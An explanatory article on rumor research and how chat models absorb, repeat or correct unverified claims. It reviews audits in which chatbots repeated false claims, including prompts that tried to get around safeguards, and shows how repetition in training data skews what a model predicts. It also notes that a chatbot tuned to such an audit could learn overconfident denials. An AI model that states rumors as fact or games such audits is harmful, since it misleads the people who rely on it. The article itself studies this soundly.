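# How language models absorb, repeat and correct unverified rumors

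## What is a rumor, and why do people repeat one?

A rumor is a claim that circulates before anyone has secure evidence for it, and it may turn out to be true or false. Psychologists have run experiments on rumor since 1902, when William Stern had people pass an account from one person to the next. Research grew quickly during the Second World War, when Americans feared that rumors would damage morale. Nearly all of this work concerns rumors passed between people, but rumors now also reach people through chat models, which are conversational language models. A rumor can reach a chat model through its training text, a web page or the user's question. The model can then repeat the claim, qualify it, deny it or decline to judge it.

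### Context, function and content

In ordinary speech, "rumor" often means a false story, or a nasty one about a colleague. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) report that their students rated "rumor" and "gossip" almost identically, and that scholars at a conference on rumor and legend could not agree on how rumor differs from legend. They attribute this confusion to a habit of considering only what the statements are about. Their own definition covers the context in which people start talking, the function the talk serves for them, and its content.

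Rumors start where people cannot tell what is going on, or where they feel at risk. When General Motors announced that it would close its plant at Ypsilanti, Michigan, it did not say when, how or why. Rumors spread among the workers that the plant would stay open to build the Saturn or the next Monte Carlo, or that the Japanese would take it over. The risk can be physical, as in a rumor that a dam is about to burst, or it can be a threat to people's sense of who they are. A false rumor spread among African Americans that the Ku Klux Klan made a certain fruit punch and put something in it to sterilize Black men. African Americans' history had given them reasons for suspicion.

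The talk then does something for the people in it. Each person first tries to explain the situation alone. When that fails, people put guesses to one another and weigh them, and DiFonzo and Bordia count both the guesses and the discussion as rumor. Where the trouble is a threat, a rumor can let people act, for example by sending out a résumé before the layoffs come. Where they cannot act, it can help them take the bad news less hard, by lowering their hopes or finding a reason for what happened. (One study of rumors on a university campus found this second, consoling kind of theme in every rumor it covered.)

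DiFonzo and Bordia define rumors as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". Questions and orders are not rumors because they are not statements, though people may ask plenty of questions while discussing a rumor. A private suspicion is not one either, because it does not circulate. "Instrumentally relevant" means that the people passing the claim on think it is useful, and more than a joke or a good story. "Unverified" means that the evidence for the claim is weak, for example that friends believe it, that it fits what one already thinks, or that one would like it to be true.

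A rumor rests on weak evidence, but it may still be true. In the week after the atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, people discussed several explanations, including that the Allies had used a fine mist of gasoline and that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. The second explanation was correct, but both were rumors because the people repeating them had no secure grounds for them. DiFonzo and Bordia explain that a true statement can rest on secure or insecure evidence, while a false one can rest only on insecure evidence, which fails under enough scrutiny. A claim can also stop being a rumor when someone confirms it, even though the claim itself hasn't changed.

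People sometimes introduce a rumor with "I heard that", but they also pass rumors on as plain fact. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported rape, killings and anarchy in New Orleans as true, relying on statements by the mayor and the police chief that later proved unsubstantiated. Anyone who tries to recognize a rumor by its wording will miss a case like this, where the claims were stated confidently and came from officials.

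Gossip is talk that passes judgment on individuals, usually on their private lives. People use it to make friends, shut others out and learn a group's rules, and it may be backed by strong evidence. DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors* gives the example "Bill and Jennifer are an item", which is gossip even when it comes from an eyewitness. An urban legend is a story with a plot and usually a moral, and it turns up in many places with the details changed. In one legend, a thief hides under a parked car and slashes a shopper's ankles. DiFonzo notes that the same story becomes a rumor when people say it happened at Jonestown Mall last Saturday night. The categories can also overlap. Talk about President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky was gossip because of its subject, and it was also rumor because people were using unverified reports to work out something that mattered to the country.

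Misinformation is a false claim, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A rumor is a claim that has not been verified, so it is misinformation only if it is false. In *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird (2023) write that they returned to the older word because they had to assess claims before anyone could establish whether they were true or what the intent behind them was. They and their colleagues at the University of Washington were tracking claims about American elections, and calling a claim misinformation meant judging it false. Responders who make that judgment too early lose the public's trust if the claim later proves valid or even possible. Spiro and Starbird give the example of the theory that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak. A chat model has the same problem when a user asks about something that happened that morning.

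### The basic law of rumor

In *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, Allport and Postman (1945) tried to explain why some events set off many rumors, using Pearl Harbor as their main case. After the Japanese attack, Americans told one another that the fleet was gone and that Hawaii had fallen. On February 20, 1942, they asked about 200 college students whether American losses were greater than the official report had stated, and 68 percent thought so. The students had an official report, but many people distrusted the Administration's candor and knew that wartime censors were at work. Allport and Postman treat such distrust as one source of ambiguity, along with a lack of news and conflicting reports that seem equally credible.

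Soon afterwards they condensed the idea into what they called the basic law of rumor. Steele, Smith and McBroom (1999), in *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications*, quote the 1946 version: how much rumor circulates depends on how important the subject is to the people concerned, multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is. In symbols,

R ~ i × a,

where R is the amount of rumor, i is importance, a is ambiguity, and the sign ~ means "varies with".

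The law multiplies importance (i) by ambiguity (a), so it predicts no rumor if either is zero. If it added them instead, a matter of great importance would breed rumor even after everyone knew the facts. Passengers care very much when their train leaves, but they have nothing to speculate about if the ticket, the board and the conductor all agree. People may have no idea why a distant town council moved its meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, but they don't speculate because they don't care. If the law is written as R = k × i × a, where R is the amount of rumor and k is a constant, one extra unit of importance adds k × a units of rumor, which is a lot when the evidence is murky and almost nothing when it is nearly clear. Officials who want fewer rumors can seldom make a subject matter less to people, so the practical advice is to clear up the ambiguity.

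The evidence for the law was thin. Allport and Postman adapted its form from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on what sways people's predictions, which did not concern rumor. Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips* (2020) gives a different origin, an analysis of 1,100 wartime rumors. Even if that were right, the analysis would be weak evidence, because a collection of rumors contains only cases in which a rumor circulated. Testing a law about when rumors arise also requires cases in which none did, including important events that nobody speculated about and obscure ones that nobody noticed. Wartime analysts sorted the 1,000 rumors from 1942 that Allport and Postman describe by motive, but nobody had scored them for importance or ambiguity. Of these rumors, 66 percent expressed hostility to some group, 25 percent fear and 2 percent a wish.

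In Allport and Postman's laboratory experiments, one person heard a description of a picture and repeated it to a second, who repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. The experiments showed how an account changes in retelling, but they could not show why people choose to retell it, because the experimenters had told everyone to. Allport and Postman acknowledged this limit and ranked motivation as the most important difference from everyday life, since their subjects were trying to be accurate and had no fears or hatreds of their own at stake.

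Ten years later, Schachter and Burdick (1955) ran a better test, reported in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*. At a girls' school where the principal had abruptly taken four students out of class, they planted a rumor linking the removals to missing examination papers. The facts were generally unclear, and the rumor spread far more and prompted far more new speculation where the issue was important than where it was relatively unimportant. This supports the law, but it doesn't show how importance affects rumors when the facts are clear. That case is needed to tell whether importance and ambiguity should be multiplied or added.

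Multiplying importance by ambiguity also raises a measurement problem, because multiplication makes sense only if both scales have a true zero, and questionnaire ratings do not. On scales from 0 to 6, a matter of the highest importance and no ambiguity scores 6 × 0 = 0, while a slightly important and slightly ambiguous one scores 1 × 1 = 1, so the second should produce more rumor. If the same scales are numbered from 1 to 7, the products become 7 and 4, and the order reverses. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, wrote that the exact relationship had "never been demonstrated", though he accepted that the formula's variables are the ones that matter. It seems right to use the formula only to identify those variables. Spiro and Starbird do this in their scheme for judging which election rumors will spread, where uncertainty and significance are two items on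 a longer list that includes trust, novelty, emotion and repetition.

### When news runs short

Shibutani saw a rumor as "improvised news", an interpretation that people build together when they lack authoritative news. Much early research instead treated a rumor as a message that starts out accurate and decays as people pass it on, which makes rumor look like a failure of communication. People who face a decision, an earthquake or an unexplained stranger want news, which they ordinarily get from the press or officials. When those sources don't provide enough, people turn to one another. Censorship therefore tends to produce more rumors, because it cuts the supply of news without reducing the demand.

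Some people want news about a subject more than others do, and rumors spread toward them. Shibutani cites a study by Leon Festinger and colleagues of a housing project where a rumor spread that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. People were passing it to those it concerned. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62 percent had heard the rumor, compared with 28 percent of the others.

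He also thought that people's standards of evidence change with their level of excitement. When a break in routine is trivial, they talk through their usual contacts and examine reports critically. In a catastrophe or a mob, they act on reports that they would question at other times. Bored people pass on rumors they do not believe at all, for entertainment. People can also act on a rumor without believing it, and DiFonzo cites examples from after the Indian earthquake of 1934.

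Both the basic law and improvised news assume that ambiguity comes first and that people then talk to resolve it. *How Idle is Idle Talk?* (Donovan, 2007) collects the objections to this assumption. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died in a car crash three years earlier and that a double had taken his place. McCartney was alive, and there was little to be unsure about. A study at the time found no joint search for an answer. Believers and skeptics settled into fixed camps, and each debunking fed the part of the rumor that alleged a cover-up. Donovan saw something similar in her own research on crime rumors in internet newsgroups. When a skeptic asked why no newspaper had reported a supposed kidnapping at a shopping mall, a believer would answer that the mall's management had paid to keep it quiet, a new claim that was harder to check. Donovan concludes that people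 often create the ambiguity themselves. If so, ambiguity is partly a result of rumor as well as a cause of it, and good information will do less than the formula suggests for people who have already decided to distrust its source.

### Anxiety and belief

The basic law has no term for emotion. Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, tested whether it needs one. She classed four groups of eight people as high or low in anxiety by their scores on the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire measuring chronic anxiety. She then gave each group a rumor about an issue relevant to it, through a member she had picked by mapping the relationships within the group. As she had predicted, the rumor passed between members more often in the high-anxiety groups. Members' later ratings of how important the issue was to them did not differ significantly between groups, which was meant to rule out importance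 as the explanation.

The study is neatly designed but very small. There were 32 people, but they heard the rumor from one another, so the number of independent trials is nearer to four. With so few people, only a large difference in importance would have been significant. The people in the anxious groups may also have differed from the calm ones in other ways, such as how much they talked.

Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, dealt with that last problem by making people anxious. They asked 24 college students to retake an examination orally. While waiting, half of them watched a classmate fail, and the other half went over easy sample questions. The students who had seen the failure repeated rumors more eagerly. They repeated frightening rumors just as often as soothing ones, however, which is awkward for the simple idea that anxious people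 spread rumors to calm themselves down. (It fits better with the idea that they want to find out whether their fear is justified.)

The psychologist Ralph Rosnow spent decades revising the basic law and ended with four factors instead of two: personal anxiety, general uncertainty, credulity (how far people believe the rumor) and the rumor's relevance to the person. As Steele and colleagues explain, he no longer held that importance simply makes a rumor more likely to spread. Some researchers had found that people were more willing to spread rumors they thought unimportant, perhaps because anyone who raises a serious false alarm has to answer for it afterwards. On this view, belief matters most when the stakes are high, since people hesitate to pass on a serious claim they doubt but will pass on a trivial one regardless. Rosnow also held that very anxious people spread a rumor whether or not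 it seems true, that people with very little anxiety do not bother to examine it, and that only those in between weigh its credibility.

*A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2006) reports evidence against that last claim. It covers two studies, one of rumors after a college student's sudden death from meningitis and one of rumors during the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. Earlier research had mostly asked whether anxious people spread more rumors than calm ones. Pezzo and Beckstead looked mainly at whether each person passed on the rumors that worried them most, out of the several they had heard, and found that people typically did not. Belief had a strong effect on transmission in both studies, while the anxiety that a rumor caused mostly had no overall effect. Belief also mattered most for the most frightening rumors, whereas in Rosnow's account it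 matters least for those. In one of the two studies, however, people who were more anxious about the situation itself did spread more rumors.

The evidence that anxiety leads people to repeat rumors comes from small experiments, and larger real events complicate it. The evidence that belief does so looks firmer. Peng, Cui and Li (2018), in a review of the field titled *Factors Influencing Rumor Transmission*, note that most studies rely on surveys, interviews and self-reports, and that few researchers have manipulated the factors they wanted to test. A frightened person who remembers passing on a rumor may also remember believing it more firmly than they did.

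### Working it out together

A rumor is what happens "when you try to figure out the truth with other people", according to DiFonzo in *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, an article from the Rochester Institute of Technology, where he taught. Bordia and DiFonzo (2004), in *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet*, followed fourteen rumors in internet discussion groups over their lifetimes and classified the statements in them. Participants proposed explanations, criticized them, presented evidence and pointed others to places where they might learn more. The same person might do one of these things early in a discussion and another later. *Rumor as group problem solving* (Bordia, DiFonzo and Chang, 1999), a related study of fourteen informal online groups, found that they developed much as earlier researchers had seen face-to-face groups develop.

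Fourteen discussions is a small sample, and rumors that people discuss at length are the most likely to look like problem-solving. The McCartney case shows that some rumors do not work this way. People also repeat rumors for social reasons. DiFonzo lists pleasing a listener and feeling better about one's own group by running down another. Still, the finding matters for chat models. In a group, different people supply doubt and evidence, and someone may challenge a weak claim two messages later. A person who asks a chat model about a rumor gets one reply, so any skepticism has to come from that reply or from the person asking.

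### How a chat model answers

A chat model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its maker first trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text, called the training data, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the network is good at predicting the next token. The maker then trains it to answer questions, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own attempts. What the network has learned is stored in those numbers. It can reproduce some passages word for word, but it doesn't store a set of documents labeled with their sources. It also contains little or nothing about events after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff.

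When a user asks a question, software combines it with the conversation so far, the maker's instructions and any pages fetched by a web search, a step called retrieval. The user usually does not see the instructions, which may require the model to cite sources or avoid certain subjects. The network uses this combined input to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering and search several times along the way. A rumor can enter through the training data, a retrieved page or the question, and in each case it makes some continuations more likely than others. Token prediction has no separate step that compares a claim with the world, so any checking depends on what the model has learned about weighing evidence and on whether it searches for evidence.

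### Four predictions

Research on people suggests four conditions under which chat models would accept rumors more often. Here, a model "accepts" a rumor when its answer states the rumor as fact or builds on it. Researchers can count such answers without settling whether a model believes anything. The predictions are analogies until someone tests them on models. A model has no job to lose or neighbors to face, so a condition that influences people might not affect it.

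Scarce reliable information should make a model more likely to accept a rumor. This scarcity corresponds to ambiguity in the basic law and to the shortage of news in Shibutani's account of rumor as improvised news. A model may lack reliable information because the event happened after its knowledge cutoff, or because its search results contain little. When a search on a topic finds few or no reliable pages and unreliable ones dominate, the topic is called a data void. If a model reliably answered "nobody has confirmed this" in such cases, that would be evidence against the prediction, and the model would be doing better than many people.

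A model should be more likely to repeat a rumor when the user sounds worried or the question presupposes the rumor. The user's anxiety can affect the reply through the wording of the question. Someone frightened about a dam is likely to ask "How long do I have before it bursts?", while a calmer person asks whether the dam is sound. The first question assumes the dam will burst, which is a false premise if the dam is sound, and the easiest reply to it is a length of time. If the basic law of rumor, which multiplies importance by ambiguity, carries over to models, the wording should matter most where reliable pages are fewest and hardly at all where the facts are settled.

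The third condition is a source that looks credible, meaning one that people take to be honest and well informed. In laboratory experiments that DiFonzo describes, people were more likely to believe a rumor about a murder when it came from someone close to the detective on the case than when it came from an elderly busybody with no connection to it. For a language model, the equivalent of the person close to the detective might be a page laid out like a newspaper or a post that names an official. A test has to vary how credible the source looks while holding the quality of the evidence constant, because a model that trusts sources with good evidence is doing what it should.

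The last factor is repetition, which makes a statement more believable. Psychologists have known about this illusory truth effect since the 1970s, and Spiro and Starbird include it in their scheme. DiFonzo describes a Wall Street stockbroker who at first doubted a false rumor about the death of Vince Foster, a White House aide, but began to believe it only because he had heard it several times. A rumor may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, or in ten search results that all derive from one post. Ten independent reports would be a good reason to believe something, so a fair test of how repetition affects a model has to use copies that add no evidence.

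## How often do chatbots repeat rumors?

Audits have measured how often chatbots repeat claims that fact-checkers already know to be false, but nobody has yet measured how often they repeat unverified rumors. In an audit, researchers put set questions to several chatbots and score the replies. In audits from 2025 and 2026, chatbots repeated the false claim in roughly a fifth to a third of their replies. Some headline figures are as high as 90 percent, largely because auditors differ in what they ask and what they count as a failure.

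### NewsGuard's monitor

The main recurring audit comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round uses ten false claims spreading online about politics, health, international affairs or companies. Analysts give each chatbot three prompts per claim, for a total of 30. The first prompt is neutral, and the second assumes that the claim is true and asks for details. In the third, the analyst poses as a propagandist who wants the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes including instructions for getting around its safeguards.

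The analysts then sort the replies into three classes. In a debunk, the chatbot refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation. In a non-answer, it declines to judge, for example because it lacks context. Any reply that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even if it also urges caution.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports how ten leading chatbots responded to false claims. They repeated the claims in 18 percent of replies in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Non-answers fell from 31 percent to zero, while the remaining replies, which debunked the claims, rose from 51 to 65 percent. Both repetitions and debunks increased because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard links the change to web search, which chatbots had adopted in the meantime.

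One way to separate accuracy from willingness to answer is to leave out the non-answers. In August 2024 the chatbots were wrong in 18 of every 69 answers, or 26 percent. A year later they were wrong in 35 of every 100. By this measure the error rate rose by about a third rather than doubling. Even that may overstate the decline in accuracy, because the older chatbots' error rate would be artificially low if they mostly declined questions they would have got wrong.

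Whether users were better off depends on how bad it is to be misled. Suppose a debunk is worth one point to the user, a non-answer zero and a repeated falsehood −c. Then 100 replies were worth 51 − 18c points in 2024 and 65 − 35c in 2025. The newer chatbots score higher only if c is below 14/17, or about 0.82. If a falsehood does as much harm as a debunk does good (c = 1), the older ones score slightly higher, by 33 points to 30. In its press release for the same audit, NewsGuard (2025) also reported that a broader fail rate, which adds non-answers to repetitions, had fallen from 49 to 35 percent.

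August 2024, the starting point, was also an unusually good month. In the monitor's first round, in July 2024, chatbots repeated the false claim in 90 of 300 replies, debunked it in 122 and gave non-answers in 88, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. The table adds two rounds from the following summer, reported in Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column leaves out non-answers.

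| Round | Repeated | Non-answer | Debunked | Wrong, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The last column has no steady trend. If the comparison starts in July 2024 instead of August, chatbots became more accurate over the year. The monitor has since become quarterly, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the repetition rate at more than 28 percent for January 2026. In the latest round, in May 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten claims. It provides the results in a report available on request.

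### Ten claims at a time

NewsGuard's broader fail rate fell from 40 percent in June 2025 to 25 percent in July. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. NewsGuard suggests that June had more breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, so false claims spread before fact checks were published. That may well be right, but chance differences in which claims were tested could also explain a drop of this size.

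A round with 11 chatbots yields 330 replies, but these cover only ten claims, the same ten for every chatbot. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the replies, so replacing one that every chatbot debunks with one that every chatbot repeats would change the result by ten percentage points. The claim that chatbots repeated most in June 2025 was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. People cited a screenshot from a flight-tracking site, though none of the flights in question had entered Iranian airspace. The *Telegraph* and News.com.au carried the story. Talbot and Olson report that six of the 11 chatbots stated it as fact six days after it first appeared.

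Replies about the same claim tend to succeed or fail together, which makes chance swings in the fail rate larger. If all 330 replies were independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of a fail rate near one third would be about 2.6 points, and chance could hardly explain a 15-point drop. But if, for illustration, fail rates vary from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error for ten claims is 25/√10, or about 8 points, and for the difference between two rounds it is about 11. On that assumption, chance could plausibly produce a 15-point drop or the famous rise from 18 to 35 percent.

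Scores for individual chatbots rest on even less data, with only 30 prompts each. The Decoder lists the results for August 2025, which range from 10 percent (three replies) for Anthropic's Claude to 57 percent for Inflection's Pi. Some changes are still large enough to take seriously. The search service Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 47 percent a year later.

### When a non-answer counts as a failure

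NewsGuard has not always counted non-answers as failures. Before it started the monitor, it tested ten chatbots on Russian disinformation. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that of 570 replies, 152 repeated the false story, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 144 declined to respond and 245 debunked it. NewsGuard grouped the refusals with the debunks as replies that contained no misinformation, which put the fail rate at 32 percent. If non-answers were counted as failures, as they are in the monitor, the rate would be 57 percent.

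Whether non-answers count as failures matters most when comparing chatbots that decline at different rates. In August 2026, Lin and Blachez reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots had failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. According to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), the Chinese chatbots declined to respond 24 percent of the time and the Western ones 0.5 percent. Subtracting these non-answers leaves repetition rates of about 29 and 23.5 percent, which reduces the gap from 29 points to between 5 and 6. Among answers given, the error rates are about 38 and 24 percent.

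All three comparisons are correct, but they suit different purposes. The repetition rates show how much false material the chatbots produce, while the rates among answers given show how far to trust an answer. The fail rates show how often a person who wants the facts doesn't get them. Lin and Blachez attribute the Chinese refusals to censorship of subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A scorer with only one category for non-answers can't distinguish such refusals from those made because the evidence is thin.

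### Questions from ordinary users

A third of the monitor's prompts come from the pretend propagandist, so its headline figure can't show how often ordinary users get false answers. The overall rate in August 2025 was 35 percent, but the rate for the other two kinds of prompt could have been anywhere from about 3 percent, if every malicious prompt succeeded, to more than 50 percent, if none did. NewsGuard defends the malicious prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the ground that propagandists really do use chatbots this way. They do, and it is worth testing for, but a chatbot that writes a false post on request has a different fault from one that misinforms a person who asked in good faith.

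NewsGuard also benefits commercially when other chatbots do badly in its audits. It supplies data to AI companies for training and guarding their models, and it has launched its own chatbot, which it promotes with its audit figure of 35 percent. It plans to ask the chatbot's most frequent users to subscribe. This commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to want confirmation from people who don't share it.

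Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims, using neutral, leading and malicious prompts. On the neutral and leading prompts, which are closer to ordinary use, the chatbots repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. OpenAI's ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 13 percent.

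The US public radio network NPR ran a similar test with NewsGuard in July 2026, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote two non-malicious questions, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one leading ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access and got 180 replies.

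NPR reviewed the replies against NewsGuard's fact checks. A reply counted as a debunk only if it began with an accurate answer or a challenge to the false premise, accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. NPR labeled mixed results "muddled" and treated them as a kind of failure. By this fairly strict standard, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

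NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting a failure only when nothing challenged the false narrative. A page of search results passed if it had even one relevant link that did not uncritically repeat the falsehood, whether or not a reader would click on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either.

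Google objected that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare ones. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The first objection has some merit, because a muddled reply can contain the right conclusion, though the warning may come several paragraphs in. The second objection limits the result to questions about stories like these. Those are the questions that matter for rumor, but most people ask about something else, so one failure in four does not imply that a quarter of everything chatbots tell people is false.

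The NPR result is close to NewsGuard's 24 percent for ordinary prompts in English, but NewsGuard chose the claims in both tests. Work by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, offers somewhat more independent support. NPR reports that Wack audited some of the same chatbots with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

### Before and after the fact check

Most people hear a rumor before anyone has published a fact check of it. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact began testing chatbots closer to that moment. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Google's Gemini a neutral question about the claim. They asked again after publishing the fact check.

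Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months. It gives no total number of replies, so we can't calculate an error rate. The 39 errors are entries in a list, and one entry covers four models that all mistook footage of a 2025 march for footage of one in May 2026. Most of the entries concern pictures or video. For instance, several models accepted a fake picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Models also mistook real material for fake, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a market fire as AI-generated.

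Of the 39 entries, 33 date from before Full Fact's articles were published and six from after. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself on the second test, but two Gemini models kept treating a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok dropped a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Some of the corrected replies cited Full Fact's article, which is good evidence that it helped. In other cases the model may have found later reporting elsewhere.

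Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Google is right that Gemini 2.5 was outdated, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, from its latest generation at the time, is also on the list several times. The objection to the developer channel, which OpenAI also raised, is stronger. A consumer app may give the model different instructions and search tools, so the trial doesn't measure how often the apps would have made these errors.

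Google's own retest is inconclusive because the company ran it after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, and new fact checks had appeared online since the original questions. NewsGuard warns in its methodology FAQ that repeating an audit weeks later gives different results for this reason.

OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. This seems to me the best objection, since most of the listed errors are about images, and a model that couldn't open a link couldn't inspect the picture. Some replies do look like guesses. When asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan, ChatGPT said it showed a car boot sale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro said it showed the back of a bus. Even so, a model that can't see a picture should tell the user that.

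### Any error at all

The largest of these studies, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, counted something different. The startup put 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs to four chatbots in the months before May 2026 and collected 12,542 replies. It adjusted other AI models until their grades agreed with those of a panel of human experts 86 percent of the time, then used them to grade the replies.

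Forum AI announced that 90 percent of chatbot answers about the coming American midterm elections were flawed. That figure combines factual errors, partisan lean and poor sources, such as a foreign state-controlled outlet. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that factual errors alone appeared in nearly 36 percent of election answers and about 30 percent of all answers. One of Forum AI's own experts wrote about the study in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, published in the newsletter anchorchange. The article's headline described the tools as "wrong 90% of the time", which blurred the distinction between factual errors and other flaws.

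Even the 30 percent is not comparable with NewsGuard's figures, because Forum AI counted a reply as inaccurate if it contained any checkable error, such as a wrong date or a stock price that was off by a few dollars. Longer replies are more likely to contain one. If each statement has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a reply with 18 independent statements has about a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.98^18) of containing at least one error. That reply could still be right about the rumor the user asked about.

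The two measures also rank the chatbots differently. Claude repeated the fewest false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 round, at 10 percent, but Forum AI found errors in 41 percent of its replies. ChatGPT's rates were 40 percent with NewsGuard and 9 percent with Forum AI. The models changed between the two studies, which probably explains part of the difference, since ChatGPT also did well in NewsGuard's 2026 test. But a chatbot can also be good at rejecting hoaxes and still get dates wrong. The grading adds some doubt too, because the judges and the experts disagreed on about 14 percent of verdicts. Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data.

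### Claims that are still open

Audits of this kind need claims whose accuracy is known, so they use ones that somebody has already disproved. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out that fact-checkers often don't know at the outset whether a claim is true. They choose claims that seem worth checking, and what they publish leans toward clear-cut cases and claims that turned out false or misleading. The rumors people encounter also include many that nobody can settle yet and some that will prove true.

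If 40 of 100 unresolved rumors later turn out to be true, a chatbot that denied all 100 will have been wrong about 40. An auditor who then tests only the 60 false ones will still give it a perfect score. A second chatbot that says each report is unconfirmed is correct in all 100 cases. Under NewsGuard's rules, however, its replies would count as non-answers, or as misinformation if they repeated the claim with a caution attached, and its broader fail rate would be 100 percent. A company that trained its chatbot to do well on such an audit would end up with something like the first one.

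Asking chatbots about a rumor sooner helps only partly. Full Fact's reporters asked their questions before publication, but by then they were already writing up their findings. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, but answering accurately about the day's news is different from handling a report that nobody can yet confirm. To measure how chatbots handle such reports, researchers would have to collect rumors before they are confirmed or disproved, including ones that later prove true. They would also have to save the chatbots' replies that day and score each one against the evidence available at the time.

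## How does a rumor enter a model during training?

A model learns a rumor the same way it learns anything else, by predicting the next word of pages that contain it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, but whole words make the example simpler.) Suppose 1,000 pages describe a warehouse fire. On 900 of them, "The cause of the fire was" is followed by "arson", the rumor. On the other 100, it is followed by "wiring", the cause investigators later found. Training on each "arson" page makes the model slightly more likely to predict "arson" at that point, and training on each "wiring" page makes it slightly less likely.

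These adjustments balance at a point that we can calculate. For each word, training imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. If p is the probability of "arson" and 1 − p that of "wiring", the total penalty over the 1,000 pages is

L(p) = −900 ln p − 100 ln(1 − p).

The slope of the loss, −900/p + 100/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.9. A network with no other cue therefore does best by giving the rumor a probability of 90 percent. The calculation uses only the number of pages on each side, so the real cause of the fire doesn't affect the result.

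The model's answers can be even more one-sided than the pages it was trained on. Nine answers in ten give arson as the cause if the software picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, and all of them do if it always picks the most probable word. Developers try to remove duplicate pages from the training text, but they can miss a rewritten copy of the same post.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested something close to this example on four models that had already finished their main training. They trained each model further on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of statements that gave a false answer. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, 27 to 33 percent when half were, and more than 55 percent when nine tenths or more were,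 with a peak of about 64 percent. These rates are below the example's 90 percent, probably because the models had already learned the right answers, which they would not have done for a new rumor. Contradictory text did not make the models noticeably more hesitant, as replies that matched neither answer stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent throughout.

### Errors that agree with one another

If the 900 wrong pages instead blamed 18 different culprits, with 50 pages for each, "wiring" would be the most probable single answer with its 100 pages, though its probability would still be only 10 percent. A rumor that everyone repeats in the same form is more likely to outrank the correct answer than scattered mistakes are, because its probability isn't divided among many answers.

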